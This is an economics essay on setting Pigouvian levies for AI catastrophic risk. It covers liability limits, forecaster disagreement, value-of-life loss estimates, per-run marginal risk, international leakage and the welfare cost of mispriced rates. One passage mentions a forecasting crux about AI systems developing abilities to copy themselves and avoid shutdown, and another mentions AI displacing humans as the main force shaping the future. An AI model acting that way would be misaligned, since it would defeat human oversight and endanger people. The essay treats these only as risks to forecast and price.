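# Setting Pigouvian levies on AI risk when estimates of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude

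## What a risk levy is and why its rate is disputed

A Pigouvian levy is a charge on an activity that harms people other than those who profit from it. The English economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that people do too much of an activity when its price leaves out part of its cost, and that a tax equal to the missing part brings the activity back to the right amount. Taxes on tobacco and carbon emissions rest at least partly on this argument.

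In principle, the argument for Pigouvian levies extends to the risk that an advanced AI system causes a catastrophe, meaning a harm too large for the responsible firm to compensate, up to human extinction. A risk levy is any tax, fee or compulsory premium meant to make an AI developer pay for the catastrophic risk it imposes on others. Its rate is disputed because whoever sets it needs a probability for an event that has never happened, and expert estimates of that probability differ by factors of a hundred or more.

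### From smoke to risk

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the harms AI may do and the taxes that might address them, use one of Pigou's own examples, industrial smoke. Suppose, with invented figures, that each tonne of coal a factory burns leaves enough soot on the neighbours' washing to cost them $30 in extra laundry. The owner pays for the coal but not the laundry, so the factory burns every tonne that brings in more than the coal costs, even if it earns the owner a profit of only $5. With a levy of $30 a tonne, those tonnes are no longer worth burning, but tonnes that earn $50 before the levy still are. The tax office does not need to know how much each tonne earns. It needs only the harm from one more tonne, which economists call the marginal external cost. If it mistakenly sets the levy at $3, much of the wasteful burning continues, and if it sets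 the levy at $300, the factory gives up a lot of burning that was worth more than the harm it caused.

For a risk, the harm from one more unit is an expected loss, that is, the loss multiplied by its chance of happening:

*levy per unit = added probability of catastrophe per unit × loss to others*

The right-hand side is the marginal external harm. The unit could be a frontier run (the training of one model at or near the limit of current capability), a quantity of computation, or a dollar of spending.

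The probability in the formula is the chance of catastrophe with this run minus the chance without it, so a forecast of how likely AI is to end in disaster overall does not supply it directly. The loss includes only harm to others, since a developer already has reason to care about its own losses. Because the formula multiplies the probability by the loss, an official who believes a probability a hundred times too high will set a levy a hundred times too high.

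### Taxes, earmarked levies and premiums

The payment can be a tax, an earmarked levy or a compulsory insurance premium. Faivre and Cen use the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of a tax as a compulsory and "unrequited" payment to government, which means that the payer gets nothing particular in return. An earmarked levy is a tax whose revenue the law reserves for a purpose, as American fuel taxes go to the Highway Trust Fund. A firm pays a compulsory insurance premium to an insurer, or to the state acting as one in a government indemnity programme, and in return the insurer must pay victims' claims up to the limit of the policy. The insurer is also responsible for estimating the risk.

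The developer's incentives depend on whether the payment rises with each further unit of the dangerous activity, and hardly at all on where the money goes. A windfall tax, which takes a share of profits above some normal level, doesn't create the right incentive, because a developer would pay heavily for a safe run that earned a fortune and nothing for a reckless run that lost money. Earmarking the revenue still matters because compensation funds are of little use against the worst outcomes. To do any good against those, the money has to be spent beforehand, for instance on inspectors and safety research.

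All of these are advance (*ex ante*) charges, due before any harm occurs and based on expected harm. The alternative is an after-the-fact (*ex post*) charge, such as court-awarded damages, which is due only once harm has occurred.

### Why a lawsuit afterwards is not enough

The law handles most accidents through liability, which lets victims sue after they are harmed. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) gives oil spills and crane accidents as examples. Under liability, a court measures the harm after it happens, whereas to set a tax the state has to estimate the risk in advance. A tanker owner who expects to pay for every spill will weigh the risk using private knowledge of the hull and the crew, so no official has to estimate it. If this worked for AI, firms would estimate the probability of catastrophe themselves and the state would not have to.

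Liability stops working when the injurer cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls parties "judgment proof" if their assets are worth less than the harm they may cause. Someone with $30,000 can lose only that amount, and so has no more reason to prevent a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one. An electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, only because its own loss is limited to $100 million, and may then spend too little on the plant's safety.

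Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A risk-neutral firm with assets *A*, smaller than *L*, minimises *x + p(x)A* instead. If its assets are a hundredth of the possible loss, it takes only the care that would suit a loss a hundred times smaller. Shavell shows that a firm with low enough assets takes no care at all. A negligence rule reduces the problem because a firm that took proper care owes nothing. But a court has to know what proper care would have been, which is far from obvious for a new kind of AI system.

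Such firms also won't buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would go towards the $70,000 they would never have had to pay. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no insurance, so an insurance premium can serve as a risk levy only if the law requires firms to insure.

The leading AI companies are much richer than Shavell's utility. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving half the shares of the largest ones into a public fund. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) cites estimates that this half is worth around $7 trillion, which puts the whole group at about $14 trillion. Companies this large could pay for a very bad accident, but not for a pandemic that killed a large part of humanity, and their shares would presumably be worth little by the time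 the claims arrived.

Liability also fails when nobody sues. In Shavell's 2010 model, an injurer whose activity does expected harm *y* per unit and who faces a lawsuit with probability *q* behaves as if the harm were only *qy*. In Shavell's account, *q* is low when victims cannot trace the harm to the injurer or have each lost too little to sue. A catastrophe could also prevent lawsuits, because human extinction would leave no claimants or courts, and the collapse of a state might leave claimants with no court. When *q* = 0, the threat of damages deters nothing, and in the model even a crude tax then does better than liability.

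An advance charge avoids both obstacles because the developer pays while it is still solvent and the government can still collect. The charge is also smaller than the damages would be. If the chance of the $100,000 accident is one in a hundred, the expected harm is $1,000, which a person with $30,000 can pay. Shavell makes the same point about taxes in general, that an injurer can often pay the expected harm but not the actual harm. If the loss is large enough, however, even a small fraction of it may exceed what a firm owns. The state can also use a levy alongside liability. Where it can use both, Shavell finds that it should apply liability in full and set the tax to cover only the expected harm that liability misses. For an AI developer, this would leave ordinary damage to lawsuits and use the levy to cover the catastrophic harm that lawsuits miss.

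To charge for a risk in advance, somebody has to estimate its probability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argues that regulators know too little about risks to control them perfectly in advance, while liability is also flawed because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, advises lawmakers to compare what the authorities know with what private parties know, and to weigh that against the chance of escaping suit, the inability to pay and administrative costs. For many hazards this comparison clearly favors one approach. AI catastrophe presents problems on nearly every factor. The regulator knows little, the developer knows perhaps somewhat more but far too little to settle the matter, and the courts cannot be the fallback. The case for charging in advance rests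 on the weakness of liability, so it holds even if one thinks every available estimate of the risk is poor.

### The contrast with carbon

Carbon is the usual model for a Pigouvian levy, and an unusually easy case. A tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same harm whoever emits it and wherever they do so. Economists disagree about how much harm that is, but they are estimating a single number that applies to every emitter, and engineers can count the tonnes. This may be why governments have used corrective taxes mainly on pollution, as Shavell (2011) observes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution to the Problem*. The paper offers a reason: for pollutants in the atmosphere, expected harm per unit varies little between polluters, while victims would struggle to prove whose emissions hurt them.

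People disagree even about what an AI risk levy should count. A levy falls on something measurable, called its levy base, and since nobody can measure risk directly, any base for a risk levy is a proxy. Candidates include computing power and tokens, the small chunks of text or other data that a model processes. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a sceptic who asks how anyone could identify a single token in a digital world where things multiply and divide at will, and who warns that a government unable to identify its tax base is "in trouble". Faivre and Cen expect firms to restructure to avoid thresholds based on model size.

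Even if everyone agreed on the frontier run as the unit, the harm per unit would differ from run to run. Two developers may use the same amount of computing power, but one tests its system for months and keeps it isolated, while the other releases its system the same week. If the tax office cannot distinguish such cases, the best single rate in Shavell's model is the average expected harm across everyone who pays the tax. That rate is too high for the careful developer and too low for the reckless one. A worse problem arises if the danger depends on precautions that the tax office cannot observe, because the tax then gives firms no reason to take them. A carbon tax largely avoids this problem because the main way to reduce the harm is to emit fewer tonnes, which the tax office can count.

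### AI taxes on the table in late 2026

American politicians spent much of 2026 proposing taxes on AI, though few of them had catastrophe in mind. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes several that appeared by August:

| Proposal | What it would charge | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar, H.R. 10044 | Tokens, at a rate linked to the unemployment rate | Jobs in child care, health care, construction and research |
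| Rep. Andrea Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Electricity at data centres above 1 megawatt, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| Sen. Ron Wyden, white paper | Gross receipts of US data-centre operators | Open to comment; Wyden's priority is people harmed by AI's economic effects |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders, S. 4825 | Shares in large AI companies, once | Payments to the public |

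Other proposals are similar. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, the subject of Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), would draw on technology companies' profits to address job losses. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Opponents also argue mostly about economics. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds objects that a tax would slow American AI development and send it elsewhere, and he fears it would go to China.

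Of these, Casar's bill works most like a risk levy, because its rate changes with a measure of harm. That measure is unemployment, and both parties accept the figure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes, but no agency publishes a probability of AI catastrophe.

Two surveys of AI taxes came out in October 2026. They are Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, and Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group. *34 Ways to Tax AI* lists options for local, state and federal government in the United States. Ten fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products and four on automation, and five are general tax reforms. Ramzanali wants taxes to raise revenue, make data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative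 investment, and check concentrated power. None of the 34 is named for catastrophic risk. This makes it unlikely that any American government charges a levy of this kind, though one could exist abroad, since the list does not cover other countries.

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, published in August, Gordon and Patel find that many supporters want an AI tax to raise money for displaced workers, though lawmakers also worry about global security. They add that a tax won't both raise a lot of money and sharply reduce AI use. This is a serious defect in a revenue tax but much less of one in a risk levy, because a risk levy is meant to reduce dangerous activity and the revenue is a by-product.

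Faivre and Cen's July survey gives the most weight to catastrophic risk as a matter for taxation, but it does not propose a rate. It lists catastrophe among the harms that AI developers impose on others. Faivre and Cen argue that developers collect the gains from frontier systems while society and future generations bear the risk, and that nothing makes developers count that risk when they decide what to scale up or release. They also call the probability of catastrophe and the expected harm inherently speculative and hard to quantify in advance. They suggest excess-profit and windfall taxes as remedies for the risks of large models, but concede that these taxes do not price any particular harm at the margin.

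American policy proposals that address catastrophe tend to focus on which models to permit. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prepared for Congress would have the government block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The largest AI companies could pay $1 billion, so the threshold includes harms well short of a catastrophe in the sense used for a risk levy. Officials would not have to price the risk, but they would still have to judge which models pose such a threat.

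## From a probability of catastrophe to a rate

To calculate a risk levy, an official needs to know how much a frontier run adds to the probability of catastrophe and how large the loss would be. Forecasters have often estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but nearly always for all AI together, not for a single run. The loss is somewhat easier to estimate, because governments already put a money value on small changes in people's risk of death.

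### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts in fields relevant to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. AI Impacts asked AI researchers a different question in a survey it has run four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's method. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI venues.

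The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much smaller exercise, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics tried to find out why they disagreed. They estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion (Matthews, 2024).

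The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from a panel that answers new questions every few months. Panellists gave separate estimates for slow AI progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Who answered | When | What counted | By when | Median |
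|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the tournament | June–October 2022 | Same | 2100 | 12% |
| Sceptics in the collaboration | April–May 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants in the collaboration | April–May 2023 | Same | 2100 | 20% |
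| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | No date | About 5% |
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | Same | 2100 | 10% |

Medians hide most of the disagreement. Seven tournament participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, almost 400,000 times higher. The gap between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters also depends on the date. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters' (0.35% against 0.01%), but for a catastrophe by 2100 the ratio was less than six.

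The 0.12% and 20% estimates need particular care because the organisers chose people who disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The roughly 170-fold gap between the groups is therefore evidence of how far apart informed people can be, but it is weak evidence of how common each view is.

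Forecasters agree much more closely about smaller disasters. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public said 35%. Liability could handle many such events, but a levy is meant to cover the larger harms, about which forecasters disagree widely.

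### Why the two sides did not converge

Participants in the adversarial collaboration spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and looking for "cruxes", questions that should mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates most. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute the change to the project's arguments.

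Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years explain only a little of it. One of the best cruxes on the list was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expects even that answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

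The two groups differ much more about the longer run. Both think it roughly 90% likely that by 2100 AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the median concerned participant expects AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expects this in 2450. They also disagree about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

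When the question covers the next thousand years and includes outcomes such as very low well-being or a large fall in population, the medians are 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. A levy based on that question would face far less disagreement about the total, but an official would have to estimate how much a training run in 2026 adds to the chance of such an outcome in 2600.

Some of the disagreement probably has little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that they had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why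 it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the failure of the argument for AI risk to persuade people with good forecasting records should count against it.

A tax office is therefore unlikely to get an agreed figure through more debate or by waiting until 2030. It could average the estimates, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average it uses.

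### What the loss is worth

Governments commonly value safety measures using the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 100,000 workers would each pay $120 for equipment that lowers their chance of a fatal accident by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $12 million, and on average the equipment would save one of them. Economists would then put the value of a statistical life at $12 million, even though nobody has put a price on any particular worker's life.

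The method suits small changes in risk because the amount people will pay is roughly proportional to the change when the change is small. A worker who would pay $120 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 would presumably pay about $240 to remove twice that risk. Proportionality fails for large risks. At the same rate, the worker would pay $6 million to remove a 50% chance of death, but hardly anyone has that much money. One frontier training run probably adds only a small risk for each person, so the method is better suited to setting a levy on the run than to valuing extinction.

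In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the method to a larger risk. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per head, and large enough to strain the assumption that the value is proportional to the risk. If the danger falls within the next two decades, Jones finds that spending 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most versions of his fuller model, at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending even if future generations count for nothing.

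Jones asks how much to spend on safety, which depends on how much risk each dollar removes. The right levy depends instead on how much risk a run adds, so a government could have good reason to charge a high levy even if it had no idea how to spend the money on safety.

In their work on what governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also start from the value of a statistical life. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, already justifies spending much more on prevention than governments do now. In their view, a democratic government can act without accepting any controversial philosophy about the far future. It could add whatever its present citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations, which Shulman and Thornley expect to be modest.

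Others would count future people directly. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* treats this as partly a choice of pure discount rate, the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. At a rate of zero, future welfare matters as much as present welfare.

If the loss from extinction includes people not yet born, its size depends heavily on the discount rate. For a rough calculation, suppose that the 3.6 million or so American births each year would otherwise have continued at that pace forever, that extinction would prevent them all, and that each missing life counts the same as a present one apart from the discount. At 1% a year, the missing people count for as much as 360 million present ones (3.6 million divided by 0.01), so the loss roughly doubles. At 0.1%, it grows nearly twelvefold. At zero, it is limited only by how long humanity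 would have lasted. Many philosophers reject the assumption that it is a loss when someone is never born. The calculation also doesn't apply to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because the survivors would still have children.

A government must also choose how much weight to give foreigners' lives. The world has more than twenty times as many people as the United States, so an American government that valued every life equally would multiply the loss by more than twenty.

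### Three levies for one run

The running example leaves out both foreigners and future generations. It is illustrative, and catastrophe in it means an event that kills everyone in the United States. About 340 million people at $12 million each gives a loss of roughly $4 quadrillion, a quadrillion being a thousand trillion. That is well over a century of American output. The three illustrative cases give these levies:

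| Probability added by one frontier run | Expected American deaths | Value per American | Levy on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 3.4 | $0.12 | $40 million |
| 1 in a million | 340 | $12 | $4 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $1,200 | $400 billion |

The column of values per person is a check on whether the method still makes sense. An American might well pay $12 to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and many households could afford even $1,200. The column of deaths shows a weakness in the calculation, which treats a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies as no worse than 340 deaths in unrelated accidents. People who think that losing a whole society is worse than losing the same number of people separately will find all three levies too low.

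The loss also has to match the event whose probability goes into the formula. The 2026 panel's definition of catastrophe includes events that kill only a little over 10% of humanity, so an official who multiplied the panel's probability by $4 quadrillion could set the levy nearly ten times too high.

One could also start with the levy and work out what probability would justify it. In a proposal for a hackathon on slowing down AI, Sammet and Wale suggest taxing training runs based on the amount of training data and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. They set the rate so that the levy on a model like the original ChatGPT would be $1 billion, about 200 times its training cost. Their calculation doesn't include a probability, but with the illustrative loss of $4 quadrillion, $1 billion is the right levy only if the run adds a 1 in 4 million risk of catastrophe.

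*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It points out that the danger, unlike that of ordinary pollution, falls on all the competitors alike, since developers would die in an extinction too. A levy still has a purpose because a company's own stake is tiny compared with the total. At a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, a company worth $1 trillion faces an expected loss of $1 million to its shareholders, against $4 billion for the American public in the example.

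### From total risk to the risk of one run

None of the three probabilities in the example comes from a survey. The simplest way to get a per-run probability from a survey would be to divide the total risk by the number of runs. Suppose developers will carry out 1,000 frontier runs before 2100. The concerned group's 20% is then 1 in 5,000 per run, and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 830,000. With a loss of $4 quadrillion, the levies would be $800 billion and $4.8 billion per run.

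These figures are averages, while the levy should match the harm from one more run. For carbon the two are close, at least over short periods, because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal argues that AI is different because the first company to train a model of a new generation creates a large risk by moving the frontier, while a company that later trains a similar or weaker model adds less. The commenter doubts that, once a more advanced model exists, a billion-dollar charge on models as powerful as ChatGPT would affect existential risk at all, and suggests charging only models close to or beyond the current state of the art, with a levy that rises the further a model exceeds a moving threshold.

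That may underestimate followers' effect on risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to end in doom. A firm that never leads can therefore add risk by making the leaders hurry. But an additional developer can also reduce risk, and in some versions of the model the entry of a cautious public developer improves welfare. The model does not support charging every run at the same rate.

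In the same model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous when it arrives depends on the number of firms. The effect on danger reverses at a critical market size. This makes it harder to predict the effect of a levy that leaves firms with less to spend. The levy would delay AGI in any market, but in some markets it would also make doom more likely once AGI arrived.

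The 2026 panel comes closer to measuring added risk, because it compares two levels of progress. The median expert puts the chance of AI-related catastrophe by 2100 eight percentage points higher in the rapid world than in the slow one. Nobody knows how far a single run moves the world from slow to rapid, but if it were, say, a ten-thousandth of the way, the run would add 8 in a million to the chance of catastrophe. Part of the eight points may also reflect other differences between the two worlds, and the Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios "partially" identify the additional risk.

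Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability to a tax because of this difficulty. Weil thinks the marginal contribution of an AI lab's actions to harm is "far less transparent" than that of a tonne of carbon dioxide, but that victims could trace harm from AI to a particular system and its developer more often than they could trace climate harm to a particular emitter.

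The comparison with carbon is fair, but Weil also concedes that any programme to reduce AI risk, his own included, must rest at least implicitly on an estimate of the size of the risk. He replies that a jury would have better evidence for its estimate, because it would make it after a system had failed in some smaller way. The jury would not have that evidence if the first serious failure were the catastrophe itself.

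In one of Weil's examples, Meta releases a model that anyone can download, Chinese labs learn from it and catch up, OpenAI rushes in response, and OpenAI's next system does great harm. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for such an indirect contribution. An advance charge doesn't require proof of who caused what, so in principle it could include such effects, though an official would have to guess their size.

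### Rivals at home and abroad

A run's contribution also depends on what would have happened without it. Jones, quoted in Stanford GSB (2026), says each lab reasons that slowing down wouldn't change what happens and that it may be safer than the others, so it should stay in the race. Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone acts sensibly from their own point of view but ends up worse off.

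A tax office that accepted this reasoning would charge almost nothing, because each of five firms racing towards the same capability could truthfully say that the other four will get there anyway. But a levy applies to all five and might delay or stop them all. The tax office should therefore compare a world in which every firm in the country pays with one in which none does. If a domestic rival takes over an abandoned run, that rival owes the levy too, so the office doesn't need to lower the rate.

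Foreign developers don't pay the levy, but they affect what its rate should be. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe added by a run at home, *q* the probability added by a run abroad, and *s* the share of abandoned home runs that foreign developers replace. Stopping one run at home then reduces the total risk by *p − sq*, and the levy should be that amount times the loss. If, in the illustrative example, both runs add one in a million and foreign developers replace half of the abandoned runs, the levy falls from $4 billion to $2 billion. If the foreign runs are three times as dangerous, *p − sq* is negative, and any levy makes Americans less safe. The risk from foreign runs counts in full because, unlike smoke from a factory that moves abroad, a catastrophe of this kind would reach Americans wherever the run took place.

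Any estimate of *s* is mostly guesswork. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, expects a US-only tax on computing to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or other places with cheap electricity and lower taxes. Faivre and Cen also warn of such leakage and consider it most likely for taxes tied to a place, such as those on domestic AI infrastructure.

When the same company merely trains its model elsewhere, a government can tax the company or its customers. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes, for economic reasons, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. Such a charge would also cover foreign-trained models sold at home, but not a foreign developer that sells nothing there. If that developer speeds up because American firms have slowed down, only an agreement between governments can bring it under a levy.

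Governments may hesitate to be the first to impose a levy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), countries may see a trade-off between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they believe others are not adopting them. An international agreement would reduce *s* in the formula, so each country that joined would strengthen the case for a high levy in the others. Jones also looks to international agreements and institutions, like those that control nuclear weapons. Without them, a small country with one frontier developer would have the weakest case for a levy, because foreign firms could easily replace almost everything the levy stopped.

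### Benefits to people who do not pay for them

Pigou's argument also implies that the government should subsidise an activity that brings others benefits the firm cannot charge for. If the activity also harms others, the right levy is the harm minus those benefits. A developer could earn a credit against the levy on a frontier run if, for example, the run produced safety methods that other developers adopted.

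Albrecht suggests that the right tax on computing could even be negative, for two possible reasons. Chipmakers learn by producing, so each additional chip may make later ones cheaper for everybody. Computing is also a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, whose makers cannot capture the value of all the inventions it leads to. Albrecht doesn't press the point, because the learning may stay inside Nvidia, which then already profits from it, and because externality arguments in general seem suspect when people can simply assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone.

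Albrecht's main objection instead rests on a well-known result in tax theory, due to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. It implies that governments should not tax the inputs that businesses use to make other things, because the tax shrinks the economy before there is anything to redistribute. Computing is such an input for drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else. This is a strong argument against taxing computing to raise money, but a weaker one against a risk levy, because the result assumes that the input does no uncompensated harm.

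How much the external benefits matter depends on which probability one accepts. In the illustrative example, the levy on a run that adds 1 in 100 million to the probability of catastrophe is $40 million, and a popular model could easily bring that much in external benefits. If the run adds 1 in 10,000, the benefits would have to reach $400 billion to offset the levy. Two officials who agree about the benefits could therefore still disagree about whether to tax or subsidise the run.

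Weil accepts that AI development may benefit others, but would reward the kinds that do through grants, tax credits and prizes, kept separate from the levy. He considers letting developers avoid paying for their risks a badly targeted subsidy. Suppose a run in the illustrative example adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and brings others $1 billion in benefits. With separate payments, the developer owes $4 billion and receives $1 billion. If it halves the risk, and the tax office can verify this, it saves $2 billion. If the government instead waived the levy because AI is good for the economy, the developer would save nothing by making the run safer.

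## What a wrong rate costs

A risk levy can be too low or too high. The loss from either mistake depends on how many training runs it adds or prevents, and on the difference between the value of those runs and the harm they do.

### Small errors and tenfold errors

Suppose, in the illustrative example, that the first frontier run is worth $9.9 billion to its developer after every cost except the levy, and that each further run is worth $0.1 billion less, so the hundredth is worth nothing. If each run does $4 billion of expected harm to others, the middle of the three cases, 60 runs are best, because the sixtieth is worth exactly $4 billion. A levy of $4 billion per run makes developers stop there.

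Suppose the levy is $3 billion instead. Developers then carry out 70 runs. The first of the ten extra runs is worth nearly as much as the harm it does, and the last falls $1 billion short. The average shortfall is $0.5 billion, so the ten runs together waste $5 billion. In general, if the rate is wrong by *e* and each further run is worth *b* less than the one before, the error changes the number of runs by *e/b*, and society loses *e/2* on the average one:

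*welfare loss = e² / 2b*

The welfare loss is the value lost, relative to the best possible outcome, when developers carry out too many or too few runs. The formula assumes that the value of each additional run falls linearly and that every run does the same harm. The loss is smaller when *b* is large, because the same error in the rate changes fewer runs. Nobody has measured *b* for frontier runs.

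The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors cost little. In the illustrative example, the right levy is $4 billion and 60 runs produce $180 billion of net value. A levy of $3.6 billion, 10% too low, loses $0.8 billion of that value. A levy of $2 billion, half the right rate, loses $20 billion, and having no levy loses $80 billion.

A tenfold error in the levy causes large losses. A levy of $0.4 billion, a tenth of the right rate, loses $64.8 billion, less than a fifth below the $80 billion lost with no levy. A levy of $8 billion, twice the right rate, also loses $80 billion. At $10 billion no run is worth carrying out, and society loses the whole $180 billion. A levy of $40 billion, ten times the right rate, loses the same $180 billion. The formula would give a much larger figure, but it stops applying once there are no runs.

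### Which mistake is worse

For larger errors, the table shows the welfare loss in the illustrative example for each combination of the three levies and the same three amounts of true harm.

| True harm per run | Levy of $0.04 billion | Levy of $4 billion | Levy of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.04 billion | None | $78 billion | $496 billion |
| $4 billion | $78 billion | None | $180 billion |
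| $400 billion | $39.3 trillion | $23.6 trillion | None |

The largest losses are in the bottom row. If the true harm is $400 billion per run and the levy is $4 billion, developers carry out 60 runs, which are worth $420 billion to them and do $24 trillion of expected harm. Overcharging can cost at most $500 billion, the value of all 100 runs, but undercharging can cost as much as there is to lose, which in the illustrative example is $4 quadrillion, or 8,000 times that amount.

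The $23.6 trillion is an expected loss, and it would probably never appear in any accounts. Sixty runs that each add a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe together add about 0.6%. More than 99 times out of 100, no catastrophe would happen and the $4 billion levy would look adequate.

Some of the disagreement among experts does not matter. Any levy above $10 billion stops every run, so officials who put the harm at $40 billion and $400 billion can agree on what to do. At the low end, charging $4 million when the true harm is $40 million costs society only about $6.5 million. The costly disagreements are between people who would stop the runs and people who would charge very little for them.

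### If the benefits are vast as well

The loss from overcharging looks small partly because the illustrative example values all 100 runs at $500 billion, a modest sum for a technology that might cure diseases or multiply incomes. If each run were worth a thousand times more, the total would be $500 trillion. If developers could collect all of that value, a levy of $400 billion per run would stop only four runs. Charging it when the true harm was $4 billion per run would lose about $0.8 trillion, a tiny part of the total. If developers could collect only a thousandth of the value, the same levy would stop every run and lose nearly the whole $500 trillion. Vast benefits therefore make overcharging dangerous mainly when they go to people who do not pay the developer for them.

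*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) asks how much extinction risk such benefits could justify. In the simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is larger than the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For Americans, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. A yearly risk of 2% gives a ratio of 5, so they should stop at once. A risk of 1% gives a ratio of 10, so they should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption.

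How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (economists call this log utility), people should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If well-being has an upper limit, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

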